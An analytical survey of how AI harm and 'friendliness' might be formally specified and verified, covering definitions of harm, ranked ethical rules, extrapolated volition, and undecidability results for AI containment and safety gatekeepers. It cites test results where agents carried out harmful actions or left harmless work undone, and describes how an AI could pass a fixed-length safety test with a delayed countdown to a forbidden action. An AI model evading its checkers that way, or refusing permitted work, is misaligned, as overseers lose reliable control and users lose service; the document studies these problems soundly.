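A program that flips one bit back and forth forever and never produces any output cannot deadlock, because each of its two states has a successor. It also satisfies every pure prohibition, meaning a rule that only forbids certain kinds of action. The proof uses the invariant "the program has produced no output", which implies that the program has done nothing forbidden. The length of this proof doesn't depend on how many prohibitions there are.

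Friendliness therefore needs liveness properties as well, such as

□(asked → ◇helped)

where ◇ means "at some later time". This formula requires that whenever a person asks for help, the AI eventually gives it. But "helped" refers to people, their surroundings and what they value, so it is as hard to define as "harmed".

The do-nothing problem also occurs in practice. In the *SEAM* tests, proprietary models carried out harmful actions far less often than other models, but they also left much of the harmless work undone. A developer who measured only harmful actions would have missed the unfinished work.

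Another way to exclude the idle program is to forbid harmful inaction, as Isaac Asimov did in his First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Such a rule can make the specification impossible to satisfy. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead too late for its driver to take over. The self-driving car can steer into the safety fence, which will injure the driver, or do nothing, which will injure him more severely. If those are its only options, it breaks the First Law either way, so no program for that car can be proved to obey the law. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) avoids this problem by requiring in its formal model that the rules always leave an agent at least one "Good" action. Anyone who writes a list of prohibitions and duties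 has to prove that the list meets this requirement before proving that an AI obeys it.

### Leaving things as the agent found them

Weld and Etzioni tried to capture part of Asimov's law in a form that a planning program could use. Their main constraint is called *dont-disturb*. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action, and let C be a condition that the user wants to protect. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

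if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the condition on the right true. To protect files, the user sets C to "f is on tape or f exists". Every existing file satisfies this at the start, so it must go on satisfying it.

Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex that is not on tape. It could accept the deletion if the file were already missing at the start, but the file is there. It could also prevent the condition under which a command deletes the file, but this command is unconditional. The planner must therefore either copy the file to tape first, which keeps C true, or refuse to use the command and look for another way to free up space. The time for the basic check grows only with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the size of the constraints. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general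 logic of time that each action was harmless, but they rejected this as computationally intractable.

A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires only that the condition hold again when the plan ends, and the user's orders override it. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards. Both *restore* and *dont-disturb* protect only what was true at the start, so no set of *dont-disturb* constraints can contradict itself, and the self-driving car's problem does not arise.

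The user has to supply every condition worth protecting. The agent also needs complete and correct information about the initial state and the effects of its actions, and it must be the only cause of change. If other people can act, the formula gives wrong answers. If a colleague deletes an unsaved file while the agent is working, the agent's plan violates the constraint. A file the colleague creates after the start is not protected, because it did not exist in W₀. Weld and Etzioni considered asking the agent to prevent harm by other people too, but feared that the agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

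A recent definition also compares the world with its earlier state. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), which concerns AI agents that damage the people or companies deploying them, a sequence of actions harms the owner if

U(s′) < U(s₀), and some action in the sequence caused the change from s₀ to s′

where U is the owner's utility, a number that measures how good a state is for the owner. This covers cases such as leaked passwords. But suppose an agent manages £100 during a crash that would have reduced it to £40, and by selling early it saves £70. The owner has less than before and the agent's sale led to that result, so the formula counts it as harm, although the owner is £30 better off than without the sale. In a boom that would have turned the £100 into £130, an agent could steal £20 and leave £110, and the formula would find no harm.

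### Comparing with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, replace the earlier state with an alternative course of events. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Let a be the action the agent took, x the circumstances, y the outcome and ā a *default action* to compare it with. The harm is

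h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

with the sum running over every outcome y* that might have followed the default action. The first factor is the probability of y*, given what actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would have been, or zero if the person would have been no better off. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

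The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The expected results for every 100 patients are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
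| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, so anyone who looks only at outcomes will rate them equally. With "no treatment" as the default, and utility 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without treatment.

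The figure of 0.1 comes from the causal model. Half of patients would recover untreated and a fifth are allergic to treatment 2. The model assumes that these traits are independent, so a tenth of patients have both. The harm would be 0 if the disease would have killed every allergic patient anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered untreated. A trial would find a recovery rate of 80 per cent in all three cases, and it could not observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A proof that a medical AI keeps expected harm below 0.05 could therefore depend on an assumption that recovery rates alone cannot confirm.

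An AI cannot reliably avoid this difficulty by learning from outcomes alone. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective defined only by actions, circumstances and outcomes can favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how outcomes arise, even if the AI retrains afterwards. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is. The definition can be useful where a causal model is available. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

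The definition also needs a default action, and Beckers and colleagues object to how it works. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero by this definition, although the medicine plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, they would compare it with no treatment.

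This is a good answer for somebody investigating a single case, but Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and sometimes the default isn't the only choice to make. In one example, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob from a distance because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice cannot stop her. The two causal models are the same apart from the labels, yet intuitively Alice harms Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. They get both answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and including it in the shooting. They conclude that whether Alice harmed Bob has no definite answer until somebody specifies the kind of harm. A person can do that after hearing the story, but a specification has to contain the decision for every story before the program runs.

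### Harm below a default level

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. Let d be the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action x with outcome o harms the person if

- u(o) < d, and
- for some alternative action x′ and better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The default explains why failing to give a present is usually not harm. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so d is his utility without them, and not receiving them leaves him no lower than d. A waiter in the United States who receives no tip falls below the default, because tips are a normal part of the job. In a country where customers seldom tip, leaving no tip does not harm the waiter.

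"Caused" has a technical meaning here. An action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, provided that the outcome would have been different without the action when some other facts are held as they actually were. Suppose an unmanned aircraft bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple comparison with doing nothing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill anyone. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths.

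Beckers and colleagues define *strict* harm by adding the condition that the alternative must not have led to a worse result. In the self-driving car example, Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle, and the default is 1. Steering into the fence harms him, but if the only alternative was to do nothing, it does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer and Bob can therefore accept the same definition and get opposite results by listing different options. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to locate such disagreements, not to resolve them.

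Richens and colleagues found a case that this definition seems to get wrong. A soldier is drowning, and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does not try, and the soldier dies. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Under the definition, the officer's inaction therefore counts as a cause of death and as harm. The condition for strict harm does not help, because the two possible results were equally bad.

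Whether harm occurred is also hard to compute. It is at least as hard as deciding causation under this definition, a problem with no known efficient solution. Beckers and colleagues expect real models to be small enough for a computer to try every possibility. Richens and colleagues answer that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so a computer could not try them all.

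These definitions use a causal model to calculate harm, so somebody must decide whose model to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI agent's expected harm with respect to the agent's own internal model. This definition suits a proof about what an AI is trying to do, but an AI that satisfies the proof could still cause harm if its beliefs are false.

### Ranking rules instead of measuring harm

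Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, avoided measuring harm and verified that an agent follows a ranking of ethical rules. An earlier version, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, controlled an unmanned aircraft. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the system, called Ethan, receives possible plans from a separate planner, each with a label listing the ethical principles it affects. A policy for the situation orders the plans by the principles they violate, and the agent picks from the top. Model checking then establishes that

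□(the agent chooses p → no available plan is better than p)

If the aircraft's engine fails, for example, the planner might offer a landing on a busy road, labelled "endangers people", or in a field, labelled "damages property". An agent with a policy that ranks people above property will choose the field, and the model checker can confirm that it will always choose this way.

This property is much closer to freedom from deadlock than the definitions of harm are. A model checker can handle it because the plans, their labels and the policy are all data inside the program, and the predicate no longer refers to the world. But if there are campers in the field and the planner does not know about them, the agent will land on them and the theorem will still hold. The theorem also allows a terrible action whenever the other available plans are worse, so the protection it gives depends on the planner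 having found good ones.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) uses a "consequence engine" that simulates the results of a robot's possible actions and keeps the most ethical actions. Its verdicts depend on the accuracy of the simulation. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions validating such systems with an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This can expose a bad policy, but it covers only selected dilemmas and assumes that the ethicist is right.

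*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), the most detailed recent successor, proposes checking formal ethical properties throughout an AI's development. Each property has a priority and a predicate that is 1 if an action violates the property and 0 otherwise. Let V(a, k) be the number of properties with priority k that action a violates. To compare actions a and b, the program finds the highest k at which V(a, k) and V(b, k) differ and prefers the action with fewer violations at that priority.

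In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates "protection of life", which has priority 100, and lying violates "truthfulness", which has priority 50, so the program chooses to lie. Nobody had to write an exception to the rule against lying, and the program can still report that the lie broke it. Some properties can be made strict, which means the program rejects any action that violates one if another action violates none of them. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every priority level, the program reports that the rules do not rank one above the other.

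Since each predicate is either 0 or 1, an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand each count as one violation of "protection of life". If the actions are otherwise equal, the program cannot choose between them. A designer could fix this by counting people, but would then have to specify how to weigh a large risk to one person against a small risk to many.

Drechsler and Plump describe a more basic limit. Their program correctly prefers an assistant that presents the facts and lets the user decide over one that uses misleading emotional pressure, but it does so because somebody has already labelled the second as manipulative. If the part of the system that labels conversations misses the manipulation, the program can make a formally correct decision in favour of the manipulative assistant. They state that any guarantee holds only relative to the chosen specification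 and world-model.

### Defining friendliness by what people would want

All these definitions leave the designers to decide what is good for people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that designers instead specify a procedure for finding this out and have the AI act on the result. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and says his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

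The AI would work out what all humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. In outline, a procedure D takes a description of all the people and the AI's knowledge K and returns their volition, V = D(people, K).

Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong when extrapolating people's wishes. *Spread* means the extrapolation is unpredictable, *muddle* means a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI should require more agreement before making something specific happen than before preventing something. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

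This moves the problem of definition into D, which Yudkowsky did not define. He described it as "something complicated" and thought that writing it as an ordinary program would be hopeless, so people would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. He also warned that naming a process does not ensure that it does what the name says. Somebody could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the movement of the plant's leaves. A theorem that the AI always acts on the output of D would still hold if D were that process.

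The AI researcher Bill Hibbard criticised the proposal on several grounds in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He doubted that the extrapolation would converge, because a prediction gives a range of possible futures and there may be no single volition that fits them all. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a similar doubt by comparing a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Yudkowsky had planned for the AI to stop safely if the extrapolation did not converge, but Hibbard concluded that the theory would then have no real effect on the future. Like the program that flips one bit, an AI that always stopped would neither harm nor help anyone, and other developers could go on building AIs by other methods.

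Hibbard also pointed out that the proposal does not explain how the AI would recognise what people want. His own plan was to have AI learn from expressions of human happiness, and Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yet Yudkowsky's system was supposed to recognise human screams, and Hibbard asked why it could read human emotions reliably if other systems could not.

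Later descriptions set stricter conditions on using the idea. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes using it with a very advanced AI if the developers are extremely confident that they can direct the AI towards complicated goals. On this view, developers must first solve the technical problem of controlling an AI's goals, and extrapolated volition does not help them solve it.

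### Understanding "friendly" without being bound by it

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected more broadly that the smiley-face example assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a tiny picture from a human face. If this is a contradiction, perhaps nobody needs to define friendliness, because a sufficiently intelligent AI will know what people mean by it.

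Hibbard was right that such an AI could tell the difference, but its goal might not depend on that knowledge. Suppose programmers give an AI a fixed scoring program G, trained to recognise smiles, and the AI chooses whatever actions will produce the highest score. As the AI learns, it builds a model M of the world that eventually distinguishes people from pictures perfectly. M also predicts that tiny pictures will score as well on G as people do and be much easier to make. The AI then makes pictures, even though M identifies them as pictures and predicts that the programmers would be horrified. Its program has no instruction to replace G based on what M contains.

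The programmers could instead tell the AI to pursue whatever M classifies as friendly. They would then have to specify which part of M represents friendliness, perhaps before the AI has learned the concept, and a mistake there would have the same effect as a mistake in G. They cannot safely leave this choice to the finished AI, because it will choose according to the goals it already has.

Language models can already recognise many harms when people describe them, but this does not ensure that they avoid causing them. In the *SEAM* tests that stated the hazard in the request, harmful actions fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 per cent for general models, but two agents built specifically for computer use still carried out the harm in 71.6 and 50.7 per cent of cases. A proof that an AI is friendly because it understands harm would have to show both that its concept of harm is right and that every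 action it takes is consistent with that concept.

### Settling for narrower prohibitions

Engineers verify useful software without defining what a good program is. They prove that it never deadlocks or writes outside a memory buffer, and they could likewise prove that an AI never deletes a file without a backup or sends a payment without a person's approval. These prohibitions can be stated precisely, especially when they refer to the program's own records and outputs. Each proof rules out one particular harm.

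A designer can also narrow the word "harm". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company's coding agent. It defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products made using the agent. This definition stipulates answers to several questions that philosophers dispute. Under it, a loss of $9 million is acceptable, and so is any injustice that costs little and injures nobody. But the definition still refers to people and products outside the program, and the safety case is an argument that harm is unlikely, with a probability below 1 in 20,000 for harm arising from human malice, for example, rather than a proof that it never happens.

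The narrower approach gives up the original claim. If X₁, …, Xₖ are the forbidden conditions, the verifier proves □¬X₁, …, □¬Xₖ. To conclude □¬Unfriendly, one also needs

Unfriendly ⇒ X₁ ∨ … ∨ Xₖ

which means that everything unfriendly is on the list. Proving this requires either a definition of "unfriendly" or at least some agreed facts about everything it could include. The rule that processes must take locks in a fixed order is also a narrow prohibition, and it works because one can prove that every deadlock over locks would break it. That proof was possible only because "deadlock" already had a definition.

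A designer can make a gap less likely by forbidding more than necessary. Forbidding all output would cover every harm the program could do by acting, but it would leave only programs as useless as the one that flips a bit. Allowing more actions makes the AI more useful but also makes it harder to be sure the list is complete. Gaps also matter more for an AI that plans than for an ordinary program. When Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot delete a file, it searches for another way to free up space, and it checks each alternative only against the conditions that have been specified.

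## Theorems on whether any procedure can certify "never unfriendly"

Suppose people have agreed on what counts as harm and reduced it to one operation that anyone can recognise, such as launching a missile. Even then, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform that operation. Several authors have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a very capable AI. Whether that follows depends largely on who chooses the program.

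### Rice's theorem and the forbidden operation

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem, known as Rice's theorem, in 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the right answer to every sum. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine, in finite time, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, so it does not prevent anyone from checking whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

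The short proof for BAD starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a procedure called Halts could always determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes any program P and uses Halts to predict whether P stops when given its own code. If Halts predicts that P will stop, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so Halts cannot exist.

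To extend this to BAD, take any program M and input w, and write a new program S that

1. runs M on w without letting M affect anything outside, then
2. performs BAD.

S performs BAD only if M stops, so

S is safe ⇔ M never halts on w

Suppose a checker could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Anyone could then find out whether M halts by writing S and giving it to the checker. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

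The proof does not depend on how terrible BAD is. Suppose that instead of performing BAD, S starts two processes that each take one lock and wait for the other's. S is then free of deadlock exactly when M never halts. So no procedure can detect deadlock in every program either, yet engineers regularly prove particular programs free of it. The theorem alone is no reason to think friendliness is harder to prove than freedom from deadlock.

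### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this reduction to argue that people could not reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. They imagine a control program that runs the AI's program R on the state of the world D only if a function Harm(R, D) predicts that this will not harm humans. But a program they call HaltHarm runs an arbitrary machine and then harms humans, just as S runs M and then performs BAD, so Harm cannot be right about every R and D.

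That leaves a gap, because a superintelligence would be one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues fill it by assuming that the AI can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

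CSER replies that engineers have no interest in arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable, whatever Rice's theorem implies about other programs. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the procedures they follow. It accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

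An AI might even run arbitrary programs and still be provably safe. Suppose it runs them inside an interpreter that skips every BAD instruction, and the rest of its code contains none. The interpreter is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, but "BAD has not happened" is an invariant because no step can make it false. If the interpreter instead obeyed BAD instructions, an input consisting of one such instruction would show that the machine is unsafe. No general procedure can determine which other inputs would make it perform BAD, but a designer who already knows the machine is unsafe has little reason to ask. Real harm seldom comes as a labelled instruction, but that is a problem of defining and modelling harm.

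A Turing-complete language does not rule out proof either. A programmer could write the two processes and their locks in C, which is Turing-complete, and the proof that they never deadlock would still hold. An invariant proof can cover every input at once, so a large input is no obstacle in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept some rate of error, however small. This follows only if the checker must give a yes or no answer for every machine, because a checker that may leave some cases undecided can be right about every program it certifies.

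Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine has some trait, such as being moral or contained, so deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible. A universal checker for BAD is still impossible, because the proof with S relies only on the halting problem. But Fox's argument means that anyone who claims a different trait is undecidable has to show that a similar construction works for it.

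### What finite evidence can confirm

If no checker can classify every program, perhaps one could still confirm all the safe ones eventually, given unlimited time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that this is also impossible. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads the code and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for programs it may permit and one for programs it must forbid. Each verdict needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that another program, the verifier V, can check in finite time. A rulebook R covers a program p if

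there is a certificate c such that V(R, p, c) = 1

V always finishes checking any given certificate, but the search for a valid one may go on forever. The results for three simple rules follow.

| Rule | Can certificates cover exactly the programs that break it? | Can certificates cover exactly the programs that keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform BAD | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
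| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

Evidence that a program performs BAD is easy to check, because a certificate can give the number of steps and the verifier can run the program for that long. Suppose that every safe program, and no unsafe one, also had a certificate of safety. Let S be a program that simulates M and performs BAD only if M halts. To find out whether M halts, one could run M while searching for a certificate that S is safe. If M halts, the run shows it, and if M never halts, the search eventually finds the certificate. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any rulebook that certifies only safe programs must fail to certify some of them.

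For the secret report, even a violation can be impossible to confirm. A program might publish 0 immediately if the secret is 0 but, if the secret is 1, run M first and publish 0 only if M halts. The two reports differ exactly when M never halts. Someone comparing them would then see a 0 in one and nothing yet in the other, and could not tell whether the missing 0 was late or would never come.

The rule that a program must answer every input fails for a similar reason. On input n, a program can run M for n steps, loop forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answer. It answers every input exactly when M never halts. Another program can ignore its input, run M, and answer only if M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M never halts. The requirement that a friendly AI eventually help whenever a person asks has the same form, so no set of certificates can cover all the programs that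 meet it or all the programs that break it.

Pérez-Acle also characterises all the rules about visible behaviour that certificates can confirm a program satisfies. Whenever a program satisfies such a rule, some finite record of what it has done must be enough to establish this, whatever it does later. A procedure must also be able to list the records that qualify. "The program calls the audit function on input 0" meets these conditions, but "The program never performs BAD" does not, because a program that has not performed BAD so far may still do so later.

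He advises rule writers to require visible actions where possible, such as a program publishing a signed statement before it acts. This makes compliance easier to confirm, but a program could publish the statement and then perform BAD, so such rules cannot replace the prohibition.

### Programs that consult their checker

There is a direct way to construct a safe program that a given rulebook leaves out. Let A be a rulebook that certifies only safe programs, and write a program q that

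1. searches for a certificate that A permits q, and
2. performs BAD if it finds one.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If a certificate for q existed, q would find it and perform BAD, so A would have certified an unsafe program. A certifies only safe programs, so no such certificate exists. The search therefore never ends and q never performs BAD, so q is a safe program that A does not certify.

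The program q consists of A's verifier plus a fixed amount of extra code, so if the verifier has n bits, q has n bits plus a constant. Adding a rule that permits q produces a new rulebook, which omits another program built the same way. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the checkers certified its q, and none of the four programs performed BAD in 100,000 steps.

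He states the same result for the rules about secrets and answers, but one case of the proof needs repair. That case requires a program that answers every input but has no certificate. His program searches for a certificate without limit and answers if it finds none, but if none exists, the search never finishes. The proof works if the program checks only the first n certificates on input n.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a similar construction to argue that no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. Its definitions are unusual. An AI is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

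In the simplest version, the AI, A, is deterministic and always gives an answer. A program queries A about whether the program itself always halts. If A answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe A cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. A human can solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

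The proof is correct, but it has little to do with harm. An AI is no more dangerous for answering "don't know" to one question about a program built around its own answers. The difficulty also doesn't separate people from machines. A second AI that trusts A could give the same short proof, and a mathematician would be in A's position if asked about a program that stops unless that mathematician says it will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

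### Time limits and random programs

Real programs do not run forever, so a gatekeeper could check only whether a program performs BAD within T steps. Running the program for T steps always settles this. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster than this in the worst case. Suppose D is such a checker. A program can run D on its own code to predict whether it will perform BAD within T steps, then do the opposite. If D finishes early enough for the program to act, D's answer is wrong. D must therefore take nearly T steps on this program, up to a constant factor that depends on the computer and the checker.

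The program can be very short, because it only has to contain D and the number T. A limit of a trillion steps takes about 40 bits to write. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must either perform BAD within 2^m steps or repeat a state and never perform it. In principle, this makes the question decidable for any real machine. But 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

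Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One gatekeeper searched the code for the forbidden operation, one ran the program for half the time and one flipped a coin. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time judged its own adversary correctly, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit.

Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then tested how many of the unsafe ones would get past a gatekeeper that ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if BAD had not happened.

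| Steps in the test | Largest share of unsafe programs that passed, at any length |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | None |

The 8-step test passed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but the share it passed rose steadily with program length, to 30.2 per cent at 24 instructions. At every length, the median unsafe program first performed BAD between its second and sixth steps. The latest first violation came at step 123, so the 128-step test caught every unsafe program.

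These figures are weak evidence about programs from an AI that is trying to pass the test. Such an AI could write a program that counts down from a large number d before performing BAD, which happens at step 2d + 3 in Pérez-Acle's machine. For any fixed test, the program will pass if d is large enough. He also left out programs whose behaviour his methods could not settle, so the figures may understate how often random programs misbehave late.

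A test can also be inconclusive when nobody is being deceptive. Like Pressler's ten-line program, one of Pérez-Acle's examples misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. It passed every test up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to about two million. A similar program that looked for a square of at least one million performed BAD at step 1,001.

For the rule about secrets, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the rule, depending on the program's length, and running the test for longer barely changed that share. Each wrongly rejected program that he examined published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

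### Checkers that reject some safe programs

A gatekeeper does not need to permit every safe program. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to permit, and A the programs it does permit. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

meaning that it permits everything it has to and nothing unsafe. If O contains every safe program, then A must equal P, which the theorems rule out. If O is smaller, a suitable A may exist. For example, a gatekeeper might be obliged to permit only programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. It can recognise these by reading the code, and all of them are safe.

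Engineers already use such gatekeepers. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs, written in a format called eBPF, to its kernel, the core that controls the machine. A verifier admits each program only if it can prove the program safe. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it meets a stated rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark's proposal that an AI should write both the code and the proof works the same way.

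The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out either method, because both are sound but incomplete. Suppose a programmer submits S with an M that never halts. S is safe, but if nobody can prove that M never halts, the gatekeeper will reject S. The programmer can then remove the BAD instruction or replace M with something easier to analyse. The gatekeeper doesn't need to solve the halting problem, because the programmer has to supply a program whose safety the gatekeeper can establish.

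How many safe programs a gatekeeper rejects depends on its methods and on the programs it receives. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. His sound methods determined whether a program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases, with no errors. A cruder rule, which permitted only systems with no BAD operation anywhere, was tested on small finite models. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. The theorems do not establish whether an AI could do everything people want using only programs that such a gatekeeper would accept. That depends on which programs people need and how good their proof methods are.

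### AIs that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can verify every possible AI. They propose starting with a finite set of models and operations that people have proved to have the required property, and building larger AIs only by combining them in ways that preserve that property. Developers could build infinitely many AIs this way, each with a proof. They also want every AI to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, because nobody can judge the output of a program that never produces any.

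A guarantee that a program halts does not by itself make its other properties decidable. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program Q that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Q halts on every input, and it outputs 0 on all of them exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could determine, for every such Q, whether it always outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

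Melo and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main example by fixing the size of the input as well. A neural network that takes L bits has 2^L possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. With 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text, there are roughly 10^301 inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that trying them all is intractable and suggest examining regions of inputs on which the network behaves linearly.

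Their more practical method adds a filter. A judge function J(i, o) determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. If J rejects the AI's output, the filter substitutes one that J accepts. Every output then satisfies J, even if nobody understands the AI. The method requires defining J, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. It also requires an acceptable output for every input, and a self-driving car that can only choose between two collisions may not have one.

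The guarantee covers one output at a time. If a language model runs in a loop as an agent, a hundred acceptable outputs might add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues point out that putting a model in a loop can remove the guarantees of both halting and acceptable behaviour. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which restores the guarantee of halting. Guaranteeing acceptable behaviour would still require extending J to judge whole sequences of actions.

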